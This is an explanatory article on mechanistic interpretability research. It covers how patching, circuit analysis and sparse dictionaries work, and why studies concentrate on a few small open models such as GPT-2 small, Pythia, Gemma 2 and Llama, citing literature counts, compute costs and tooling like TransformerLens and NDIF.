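# Why interpretability research concentrates on a few open models, and what that does to its conclusions

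## What are the standard open models, and how are they studied?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's parameters and the numbers that pass through it when it runs, and try to find the mechanism behind a behaviour, meaning the internal computation that produces it. They have to read the internal numbers and usually change them too, which they cannot do through a chat window. Open-weight models allow this because anyone can download their trained parameters, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. The field's standard models are the few open-weight models that its papers have long used by default, chiefly GPT-2 small, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama.

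### Inside a transformer

All of the standard models are transformers, as are the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in Llama 3, twice that in Gemma 2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. To predict the next token, the model converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every vocabulary entry.

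Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's vector. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming that information or retrieving facts.

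Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the components below. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much a single head contributed to an answer.

A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input, change with every prompt. Most of the methods below operate on activations. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so a researcher can test all 144 heads one at a time, while the largest Llama 3 model has 16,128 heads.

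### Patching, circuits and dictionaries

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

Activation patching, the usual test, replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input and checks whether the output changes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The capital city of France is" and the same words with Italy. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, where it predicts "Paris" and "Rome" respectively, and stores all the activations. The researcher then runs the France prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component, such as a single attention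 head, with its value from the Italy run. If "Paris" becomes less likely, the model needed that head's contribution to produce the answer. Conversely, putting one France activation into the Italy run shows whether that component alone is enough to restore "Paris" to some degree.

The result depends on the measure and the replacement value, two choices that are easy to overlook. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome", because a component that raises both equally doesn't change the gap. Some researchers replace a component's output with zeros, which can push the network into a state it never reached in training. Performance may then collapse because of that unfamiliar state, rather than because the network lost what the component normally does.

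Circuit analysis uses tests of this kind to look for a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a particular task. It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and a circuit is a small subgraph. One simple circuit continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared once, and "D" now appears again. A "previous token head" has already recorded, at the position of the first "urs", that "D" came just before it. An "induction head" at the second "D" uses this information to raise the probability of "urs". Researchers have since described larger circuits, including one in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

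To test a proposed circuit, researchers collect prompts that exercise the ability being studied. The circuit passes if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts. The evidence therefore covers one network, one set of prompts and one scoring method. Even within those limits, the account may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

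Researchers use dictionaries to break the network into parts. Single neurons are poor units because many respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image-recognition networks, describes one neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, each a particular combination of neurons. They call a direction a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable concept. A dictionary is a large set of such directions found by a training procedure.

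The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder *D* tries to rebuild *h* from the few that remain. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty on the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. For GPT-2 small, with its width of 768, a dictionary eight times as wide would hold 6,144 features. To label one of them, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common.

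A transcoder is also sparse, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs an activation that the model has already produced. Both kinds of dictionary have to be trained on the activations of a particular network, usually at one location, so a different model needs a new one. A plausible label does not establish what a feature does, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal role in the model.

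### The standard models

GPT-2 is the oldest of the group. OpenAI released GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, in February 2019 and held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. It completed the staged release later that year by publishing the version with 1.5 billion parameters, together with code and weights. The shape of GPT-2 small has become something of a template. MosaicML, a company that makes training software, lists the same 12 layers, 12 heads and width of 768 for its own GPT-2 of about this size.

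EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for research, as a family of models that vary in size while nearly everything else stays the same (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The researchers trained eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the documents in the same order every time. They also saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are snapshots of its parameters during training, so that others could study how mechanisms form. When consistency conflicted with performance, they chose consistency. For instance, they gave the small models a layer design generally recommended only for large ones. They also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, for a total of sixteen models.

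The suite later grew to ten sizes. For five of them, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training nine times with different random seeds. The other standard families lack such repeated runs. A seed determines the parameters' random starting values and, in these runs, also how the training text is split into batches. The researchers stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost of computing.

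Companies built Gemma 2 and Llama 3 to be capable models, and interpretability researchers adopted them afterwards. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team explains in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it trained the two smaller sizes by distillation. They learned to match the probabilities that a larger model assigned to all possible next tokens, rather than to predict the actual next token. Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained its largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many as a Pythia model saw. Both companies published base models, which only continue text, alongside versions trained further to follow instructions.

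| Family | Year | Sizes (parameters) | Layers, heads per layer, width | What researchers get beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 124M (largest GPT-2: 1.5B) | 12, 12, 768 | Code; only the final checkpoint; no training data |
| Pythia | 2023 | Ten sizes, 14M to 12B | 70M: 6, 8, 512; 12B: 36, 40, 5,120 | Training code; public data in a known order; 154 checkpoints per model; nine extra seeds at five sizes (2025) |
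| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2B: 26, 8, 2,304; 9B: 42, 16, 3,584; 27B: 46, 32, 4,608 | Instruction-tuned versions; ready-made dictionaries (Gemma Scope); no training data |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 8B: 32, 32, 4,096; 70B: 80, 64, 8,192; 405B: 126, 128, 16,384 | Instruction-tuned versions; ready-made dictionaries for the 8B model of version 3.1 (Llama Scope); no training data |

M stands for million and B for billion. The 8B and 70B Llama models first appeared in April 2024, and the 405B model followed that July with version 3.1. The Gemma 3 family, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, and the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, joined the standard set later.

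### One network or all of them?

A name such as "GPT-2 small" can mean a design or a model instance, which is a single trained network determined by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. The file that OpenAI published in 2019 is one instance. Other groups have since trained GPT-2 from scratch, and their networks have the same architecture but different parameters. The name Pythia-410M now covers ten instances trained on the standard Pile, one for each seed. Finding a circuit in OpenAI's file does not, strictly speaking, show that other instances of GPT-2 have it.

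To generalize from the models studied to language models as a whole, a researcher needs some version of universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues gave the best-known statement of it, as one of three openly speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They were writing about image-recognition networks, and their evidence was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such simple visual features were typical or exceptional.

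They also said that a proper demonstration would require carefully characterising a feature, finding that same feature in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each. Finding neurons in two networks that tend to fire together is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would do that despite being importantly different features.

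If universality fails, circuit research can continue, but Olah and colleagues think researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year. They compare this to a biology in which every species had its own unrelated set of organelles. Rai and colleagues point out that many findings about language models come from toy or small networks, and that without universality, each new model would need a large investigation of its own for each task.

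Barez and colleagues take an intermediate position. They distinguish weak universality, in which networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak form and much less for the strong. This matters in practice because two models could solve the IOI task by the same steps without sharing any heads or directions, so a researcher who found one of these in the first model couldn't expect to find it in the second.

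Even if a mechanism is universal, researchers still have to find it, and where they look is a separate problem. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark and searches under a street lamp because he can see there. In interpretability, the effect has two forms, which need different remedies.

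The problem has two parts. The first is the choice of easy models, meaning small networks that run on modest hardware and that other people have already prepared for study. The second is the choice of easy tasks. Patching works most cleanly when two prompts differ by a word and the answer is a single token, as with Paris and Rome, so such tasks are attractive whatever the model. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to trace. A researcher who moves from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 405B but keeps the one-token tasks has dealt with only the first part of the problem.

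The two forms reinforce each other, since choosing a small model rules out studying many hard tasks. Researchers can't locate the mechanism for an ability that the model doesn't have. Van der Wal and colleagues found that none of their Pythia models, which had up to 410 million parameters, beat chance on four of the harder multiple-choice benchmarks they used, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

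The field's reliance on a few models therefore raises two questions, whether the choice of model biases what researchers discover and how far their results generalise. A good answer to one does not settle the other. Even if every circuit found in GPT-2 small recurred in every larger model, those circuits could still give a lopsided picture of what larger models do, because they would leave out whatever GPT-2 small is too limited to contain.

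## How concentrated is the research?

How much either question matters depends on how much of the literature relies on the same few models. Nobody appears to have published a count of recent mechanistic papers by the model they study. The existing counts are older or narrower. Of the two main ones, one measures how capable the studied models are, and the other measures which models are studied.

### How capable are the studied models?

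Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 survey of interpretability. They excluded surveys, tutorials, software reports and anything without experiments, along with papers from before 2019 and papers that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each one, they noted the largest open-weight model it studied and looked up that model's MMLU score.

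MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The scores came from two public leaderboards. A few models, mostly relatives of an older Google model called BERT, were on neither, so the researchers gave each one the score of the model nearest in size. This substitution is crude but probably harmless, since models that small tend to score near chance.

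In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%. GPT-2 and every size of Pythia score well below that, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

This is a cautious estimate because it counts only the largest model in each paper. A paper that ran nearly all its experiments on GPT-2 small and then checked one result on a 70-billion-parameter model would count as a study of the larger one. The sample is a bigger worry, because people writing a narrative survey cite work that helps them explain the field. That favours well-known papers, which often used an early model that was easy to work with. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also had a reason to look for a gap, since they were presenting a shared service for experiments on very large models, although they did publish their data and code.

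The 60.6% figure also measures capability rather than concentration. It would be the same if those papers had used a hundred different weak models, and it could fall quickly without the field becoming more varied. Gemma 2 2B scores above 50% on MMLU, so every group that uses Pythia could cross the 40% line by switching to that one model.

The same paper also compares model sizes. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the surveyed papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. The ratio would also grow if developers released larger models and researchers kept studying the same sizes, so the increase doesn't mean that researchers moved to smaller models.

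### Which models are they?

The best source for the names of the models studied is a review of a single subfield. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) collected studies of transformers' syntactic abilities, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They searched Google Scholar by keyword, followed the references of six earlier reviews, and found 636 candidates. They kept 337 articles, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025, and extracted 3,074 results from them.

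BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62%. RoBERTa and mBERT are variants of BERT, so GPT-2 accounts for at least 4% of the results. The remaining 38% come from all other models.

This search is much more careful than a survey's bibliography, and its database is public. But the database counts results rather than papers, so an article that tests one model on twenty constructions carries more weight than one that tests it on two, and a single large study can dominate a category. In the data on accuracy outside the standard benchmarks, one study contributed 77% of the scores for agreement.

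The subfield is also unusual in that linguists took up BERT early. The review covers those years, so its totals describe the accumulated literature better than current practice. Graichen and colleagues class 140 of the 337 articles as mechanistic, but their definition includes most work that looks inside a model, and the 30% and 58% figures are for the whole database. They also left out blog posts, where a good deal of mechanistic work first appears. English and a few well-studied grammatical phenomena also dominate the database. Graichen and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the trend, and think researchers are starting to choose a wider range of models, and for better reasons.

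The only evidence for mechanistic interpretability as a whole is expert judgement. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review collects the views of about thirty researchers, write that the vast majority of the work has covered "just three model families", by which they mean image-recognition networks, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. They give examples of work on each family but no tally. Their examples for the GPT family include both the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and a tiny transformer trained to do modular addition, and Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama would presumably fit in it too. The families are so broad that the statement could be true even if the field studied fifty different language models. It describes concentration on a few architectures, and that has changed little. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still found that nearly all the methods they surveyed had been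 developed and tested on transformers that predict the next token. Designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running memory instead of using attention, have been studied far less.

### What nobody has counted

It would be feasible to count directly which models were studied in 2025 and 2026. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, retrieved more than 14,000 papers on interpreting language technology and used a language model to select about 2,000 relevant ones. The language model also labelled each paper by its method and by properties such as whether it explains one prediction or a model's general behaviour. Its labels agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. The labels did not include the model under study, but the same procedure could have recorded it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, noted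 the architecture and scale of the models in each study they reviewed, but they aimed to map the available tools, not to measure concentration.

Download figures are more recent, though they cover everyone who uses open models, not just researchers. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of all downloads.

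These numbers are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software tests, which especially inflates the totals for small models. A company that copies a model once and then serves it to millions of people may add only one download. The dataset also begins with models released after ChatGPT, so it leaves out BERT and GPT-2. Still, it suggests that much of the open-model world shares interpretability researchers' preference for small models and their concentration on a few families.

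### From BERT to Qwen

The default model has changed several times, which helps make sense of the counts. Google released BERT in 2018. It reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words, whereas GPT-2 reads from left to right. Both gave researchers attention patterns to study, but BERT attracted so much work that people called the literature "BERTology". Graichen and colleagues attribute its popularity to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many kinds of question.

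Researchers often studied BERT by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. Probing can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. After an influential critique in 2022, the number of probing studies of BERT-like models in the syntax database fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023. Newer papers have mostly studied models that process text from left to right. Because the methods and the models changed at about the same time, it is hard to say how far either change drove the other.

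GPT-2 small became the usual subject of circuit analysis, most visibly in work on the IOI circuit. Researchers added Pythia in 2023, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 in 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen later. Barez and colleagues date the first dictionaries for models with billions of parameters to around 2024.

Two papers illustrate the changeover. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a 2024 study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. The original study used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. The replication kept both and added Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the findings carried over. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, used two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, between 2 and 9 billion parameters, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. It included neither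 GPT-2 nor Pythia. Two papers can't establish a trend, but the 2026 study used three companies' models, a noticeably wider selection than the two research families in the 2024 study.

Interpretability researchers' choice of models has only loosely followed the wider market. Lambert and Brand also describe "eras of model defaults", in which Llama and the French company Mistral's models led first, Llama 3 took over in 2024, and Qwen has led since. They measure this partly by derivatives, the new models that people make by training an existing one further. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Gemma 2 became a standard subject of interpretability research, while Mistral's models did not. Gemma has held only about 10% of derivatives over the past year, and its releases did little to slow Qwen, so general popularity can't fully explain why researchers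 chose Gemma 2.

### Could a shortage of capable open models explain the pattern?

One explanation for this pattern is that researchers study weak models because the strong ones are closed, which had some merit in 2023. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, combined four benchmarks into a scale on which the best model of each period scores 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, then among the strongest open models, scored 39.9. Nobody outside a few companies could have examined the internals of a model as capable as the ones the public was using.

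However, the shortage of capable models doesn't explain why so many papers studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, the month from which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues calculated their 60.6% figure. Its largest version scored above 60%, and Llama 2 70B came close to 70% that summer. Some of the papers must have been under way before these models existed, since a paper that appears in spring 2023 usually rests on experiments from 2022, but this is less likely for later papers in the sample. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that a lack of capable models accounts for part of the gap, but think that engineering and infrastructure may account for some of it too.

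Since then, open models have nearly caught up. According to SemiAnalysis, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o that December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag as the number of days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

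Interpretability research is slow to adopt new models. The newest models in the character-counting study of April 2026 were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, both released in September 2024, about nineteen months earlier. That selection was up to date by the field's standards, but its models were several times further behind the frontier than the best open models, which were much stronger and available to download.

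They may not have been able to run it, though. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about 350 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B and more than 22,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. A weaker version of the shortage explanation therefore still holds. Open models close to the frontier exist, but they are too large for most research groups to study their internals.

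This still doesn't explain the choice of older models. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the models in the 2025 replication, are nearly the same size and need similar hardware, but Pythia scores near chance on MMLU and Llama scores above 60%. A group that could run Pythia could generally have run Llama from July 2024 onwards, so hardware limits don't explain why researchers kept using Pythia after that. Some wanted its training checkpoints, which Llama lacks. Others were working with code and earlier results that already assumed the older model.

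## How did computing cost and software favour these models?

Computing cost limits which model sizes a group can consider, but it can't determine the choice between models of similar size. For some experiments, the cost rises much faster than the parameter count.

### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a researcher loads its parameters into the memory of a GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic. At the usual two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small takes about 0.25 GB, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 16 GB, and Llama 3.1 405B 810 GB. One research GPU, such as an Nvidia A100 or H100, holds 80 GB. The 8B model leaves most of that free, while the 405B model needs eleven GPUs for its parameters alone.

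Large models also require extra engineering. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that labs with 80 GB GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and they describe anything larger as a leap in complexity. Researchers then have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiment code to the split.

Saved activations also take up storage. Keeping one residual-stream vector per layer takes about 18 kilobytes per token in GPT-2 small and 4.1 megabytes in Llama 3.1 405B. For a million tokens, a modest amount of text, that comes to about 18 gigabytes and 4.1 terabytes.

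Parameters can be stored in fewer than the conventional two bytes each. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which presents a UK government tool for examining very large models, reports a test of Kimi K2.5 on sixteen H100 GPUs. The model's trillion parameters would need 2,000 GB at two bytes each, but the GPUs had 1,280 GB in total, so the parameters must have been stored in a more compact format. Such compression rounds the parameters, so the researcher is studying a slightly different network.

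### Testing every pair of heads

Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running Llama 3.1 8B takes about 65 times as much computation as running GPT-2 small on a prompt of the same length. The larger model also has more components to test.

Patching attention heads one at a time can miss a mechanism that two heads share, because when the researcher disables one head, the other may still produce the answer. Checking for this thoroughly means patching every pair, and a model with *n* heads has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a model with seven times as many heads has about fifty times as many pairs to patch.

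| Model | Weights | 80 GB GPUs to hold them | Heads | Pairs of heads | Cost of testing all pairs (GPT-2 small = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 1 | 144 | 10,296 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 1 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 3,300 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 141 GB | 2 | 5,120 | 13,104,640 | 720,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | 16,128 | 130,048,128 | 41 million |

The last column is the number of pairs multiplied by the compute needed for each run. Llama 3.1 8B has about 51 times as many pairs, and each run takes 65 times as much compute.

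GPT-2 small needs so little compute that a ratio of 3,300 is not prohibitive. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on H100 hardware, and a batch of 32 IOI prompts took about a third of a second in Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, all 523,776 pairs in that model would take about 49 hours. GPT-2 small would need less than 13 minutes, even if it ran no faster than GPT-2 XL, which is twelve times its size. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 70 years of GPU time by the same calculation.

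The exhaustive test therefore takes too much computing to run on the largest model, but on the 8B model it is only slow. That still matters because researchers usually run an experiment more than once. Each change to the replacement value, the measure or the prompts takes another two days to test on Llama, compared with a few minutes on GPT-2 small.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating what each patch would do. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as each number in an activation changes. A backward pass, which developers also use in training, computes the gradients for every component at once.

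Nanda (2024), in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, gives the estimate for moving an activation from prompt A into a run on prompt B:

effect ≈ (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) · *g*<sub>B</sub>

Here *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> are the component's activations on the two prompts, and *g*<sub>B</sub> is the gradient of the score on prompt B. In the France and Italy example, the researcher runs both prompts, does one backward pass on the France run, and can then estimate the effect of every possible patch from Italy.

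The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes. Patching each head separately takes 144 forward passes in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. With real patching, screening Llama takes about 460 times as much compute as screening GPT-2 small, but with the estimate it takes only about 65 times as much. However, the estimate needs more memory, because the GPU has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass.

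The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation, and attention often doesn't. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens and scores the first one 6 points higher. The softmax function, which turns these scores into weights, gives the first token a weight of 0.998. The gradient there is close to zero, so if a patch lowers that token's score by 8 points, the linear estimate predicts that its weight will fall by only 0.02. It actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12. A researcher who relied on the estimate would dismiss a patch that moves most of the head's attention to the other token.

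Nanda says the estimate works reasonably well in practice, but concedes that the post in which Nanda introduced it tested this poorly. Google DeepMind researchers later tested it more systematically in a paper on a refined version, AtP*. Nanda reports that they found attribution patching to be a good approximation, and the best of the methods compared when computing time is limited. AtP* handles the flat parts of the attention curve better. Another variant uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two activations. It is slower because each point needs its own backward pass, but Nanda thinks it is probably more accurate.

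Researchers still need to test pairs of heads by patching them together, because a linear estimate from gradients for two heads is little more than the sum of their separate estimates. It leaves out the interaction that made the pair worth testing. Gradients are better suited to narrowing a long list of candidates, which the researcher can then patch.

### TransformerLens and the supported models

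These shortcuts made many experiments affordable on models of around 8 billion parameters, but researchers also needed software to examine the models' internals. They have usually chosen TransformerLens, an open-source library that Nanda wrote after he left Anthropic and found little public software for this purpose. *reward-lens* (2026), the manual for a rival library, calls TransformerLens the "de-facto substrate" of mechanistic work on models that generate text.

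TransformerLens is useful mainly because it gives the same part the same name in every model it supports. Developers organise their code differently, so in the versions that Hugging Face distributes, the stack of layers is called "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama. In the TransformerLens migration guide, "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" refers to the residual stream as it enters the first layer, and "blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern" to that layer's attention weights. Each name marks a hook, a point where the researcher can attach a function that reads or replaces the activations while the model runs. A single command runs a prompt and saves the activations at all the hooks.

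Activation patching takes a few lines of code on a supported model, and the same code works on other supported models with little change. On an unsupported model, the researcher first has to find where the developer's code computes each quantity. Some quantities may not be available, since fast implementations of attention never store the full table of attention weights.

Mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update to Hugging Face's code that changed what a Llama or Qwen layer returns. A layer used to return a short list with the activations as the first item, but after the update it returned the activations themselves. Code that still took the first item would get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch, often with no error message. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

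Using a supported model saves the researcher's time rather than computing time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that TransformerLens patched Llama 3.1 8B at about the same speed as three other libraries but took roughly three times as long to load a model.

Until 2026, software support for models was scarce. TransformerLens reimplemented each model inside one general transformer, so every new architecture took substantial programming, and any difference from the original could introduce errors. Larson (2026), who now maintains the library, calls this its biggest "pain point" in *TransformerLens 3.0* and says that support lagged behind the field while requests for particular models piled up. Older models were therefore more likely to be supported and to have had the errors in their reimplementations found.

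The design of TransformerLens also favoured models that output a set of probabilities over a vocabulary. A reward model, which developers use in training to grade another model's answers, produces a single score instead. The *reward-lens* developers concluded that a new implementation would be cleaner than adapting TransformerLens, so they had to rebuild the system of hooks themselves.

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, removed much of this obstacle. It keeps Hugging Face's implementation of each model and adds an adapter that translates the names. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families, and the library now covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Support for Mamba is still experimental, and the main test suite excludes it because the tests check for transformer components. The release is too recent to have influenced most of the published literature.

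Dumas's library, nnterp, had taken a similar approach the year before, using uniform names across more than 50 model variants. Support for newer designs can still lag. The library worked with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for instance, but could not yet read their attention weights.

### Learning on GPT-2 small

Newcomers meet GPT-2 small before they have any reason to choose a model. The first example on the introductory page for TransformerLens loads it on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models require a Hugging Face access token, a minor obstacle that GPT-2 doesn't have. According to the page, readers can solve important open problems "with a small model in a Colab notebook", a free programming environment that runs in a browser.

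It then sends them to ARENA, a course by Callum McDougall. The exercises include writing GPT-2 from scratch, finding induction heads and replicating the IOI circuit. This is sensible because students can compare their results with published answers. They also finish with working code and some intuition for one particular network.

Nanda's reading list recommends the IOI paper as a classic, and Nanda reports getting "a ton of value" from replicating the circuit. But Nanda also writes that this style of work has fallen somewhat out of fashion since 2023, and that there is little value in doing more of it by hand in small models. So the list recommends GPT-2 small for practice but discourages new research on it. ARENA has also added a tutorial on NNsight, a library designed with much larger models in mind. Nobody appears to have measured how many students keep using the model they learned on,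 so the influence of tutorials is plausible but unproven.

### Running experiments on a shared copy

NNsight lets a researcher write an experiment on a laptop and run it on a model hosted elsewhere. It works with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both so that many researchers could share one loaded copy of a large model instead of each paying to host their own.

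In one NNsight example, a researcher writes a few lines of code that set three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then completes the sentence with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight records the researcher's code as an intervention graph before executing it. The graph describes which values to read from the model, what to calculate from them, and where to write the results back. The only ordering rule is that an edit can't depend on a value the model computes after the point of the edit.

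With one extra setting, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into a run of the preloaded model and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. In a patching experiment, that can be a single score, so gigabytes of activations don't have to cross the network. Users' edits don't interfere with one another because each graph affects only its own run and leaves the shared parameters unchanged.

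Sending a request to a remote service takes time, which matters more when the model is small. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a local machine on Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found that the remote service was faster only from about 3 billion parameters upwards. NDIF's page *The Fabric* suggests developing a method on a small local model and then running the same code on a large remote one. Researchers who follow this advice will still make their early decisions, such as which task to study, on a small model.

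### What NDIF offers and who uses it

In 2026, NDIF mainly promoted Llama. That April, its *Get Started* page mentioned several sizes of Llama 3.1 along with DeepSeek-R1 models, all free to use. In June, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* described Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means users have to wait for the larger two to load. Researchers can also request other models, including training checkpoints. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists gpt-oss-20B and the older GPT-J-6B too.

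A shared service of this kind can lead people to study more model sizes but fewer model families, because preloaded models are the easiest to use. One of them, Llama 3.1, was almost two years old by June 2026.

It is unclear whether researchers have moved to larger models. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or NNsight, but NNsight also runs locally on models of any size, so the total doesn't show how many studied a large one. A 2026 conference abstract from the project, *NDIF*, still attributes the focus on small models to limited computing power, but its evidence is the project's 2024 literature survey, which doesn't cover later work.

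NDIF's publicly funded hardware is for users with a US affiliation or collaborator, so a team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany built a compatible service for a European pilot. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 researchers from seven countries used it in May and June 2025, and that traffic rose to more than 700 requests in a day. Users liked working without their own hardware, but downloads of activation data were slow and some runs failed.

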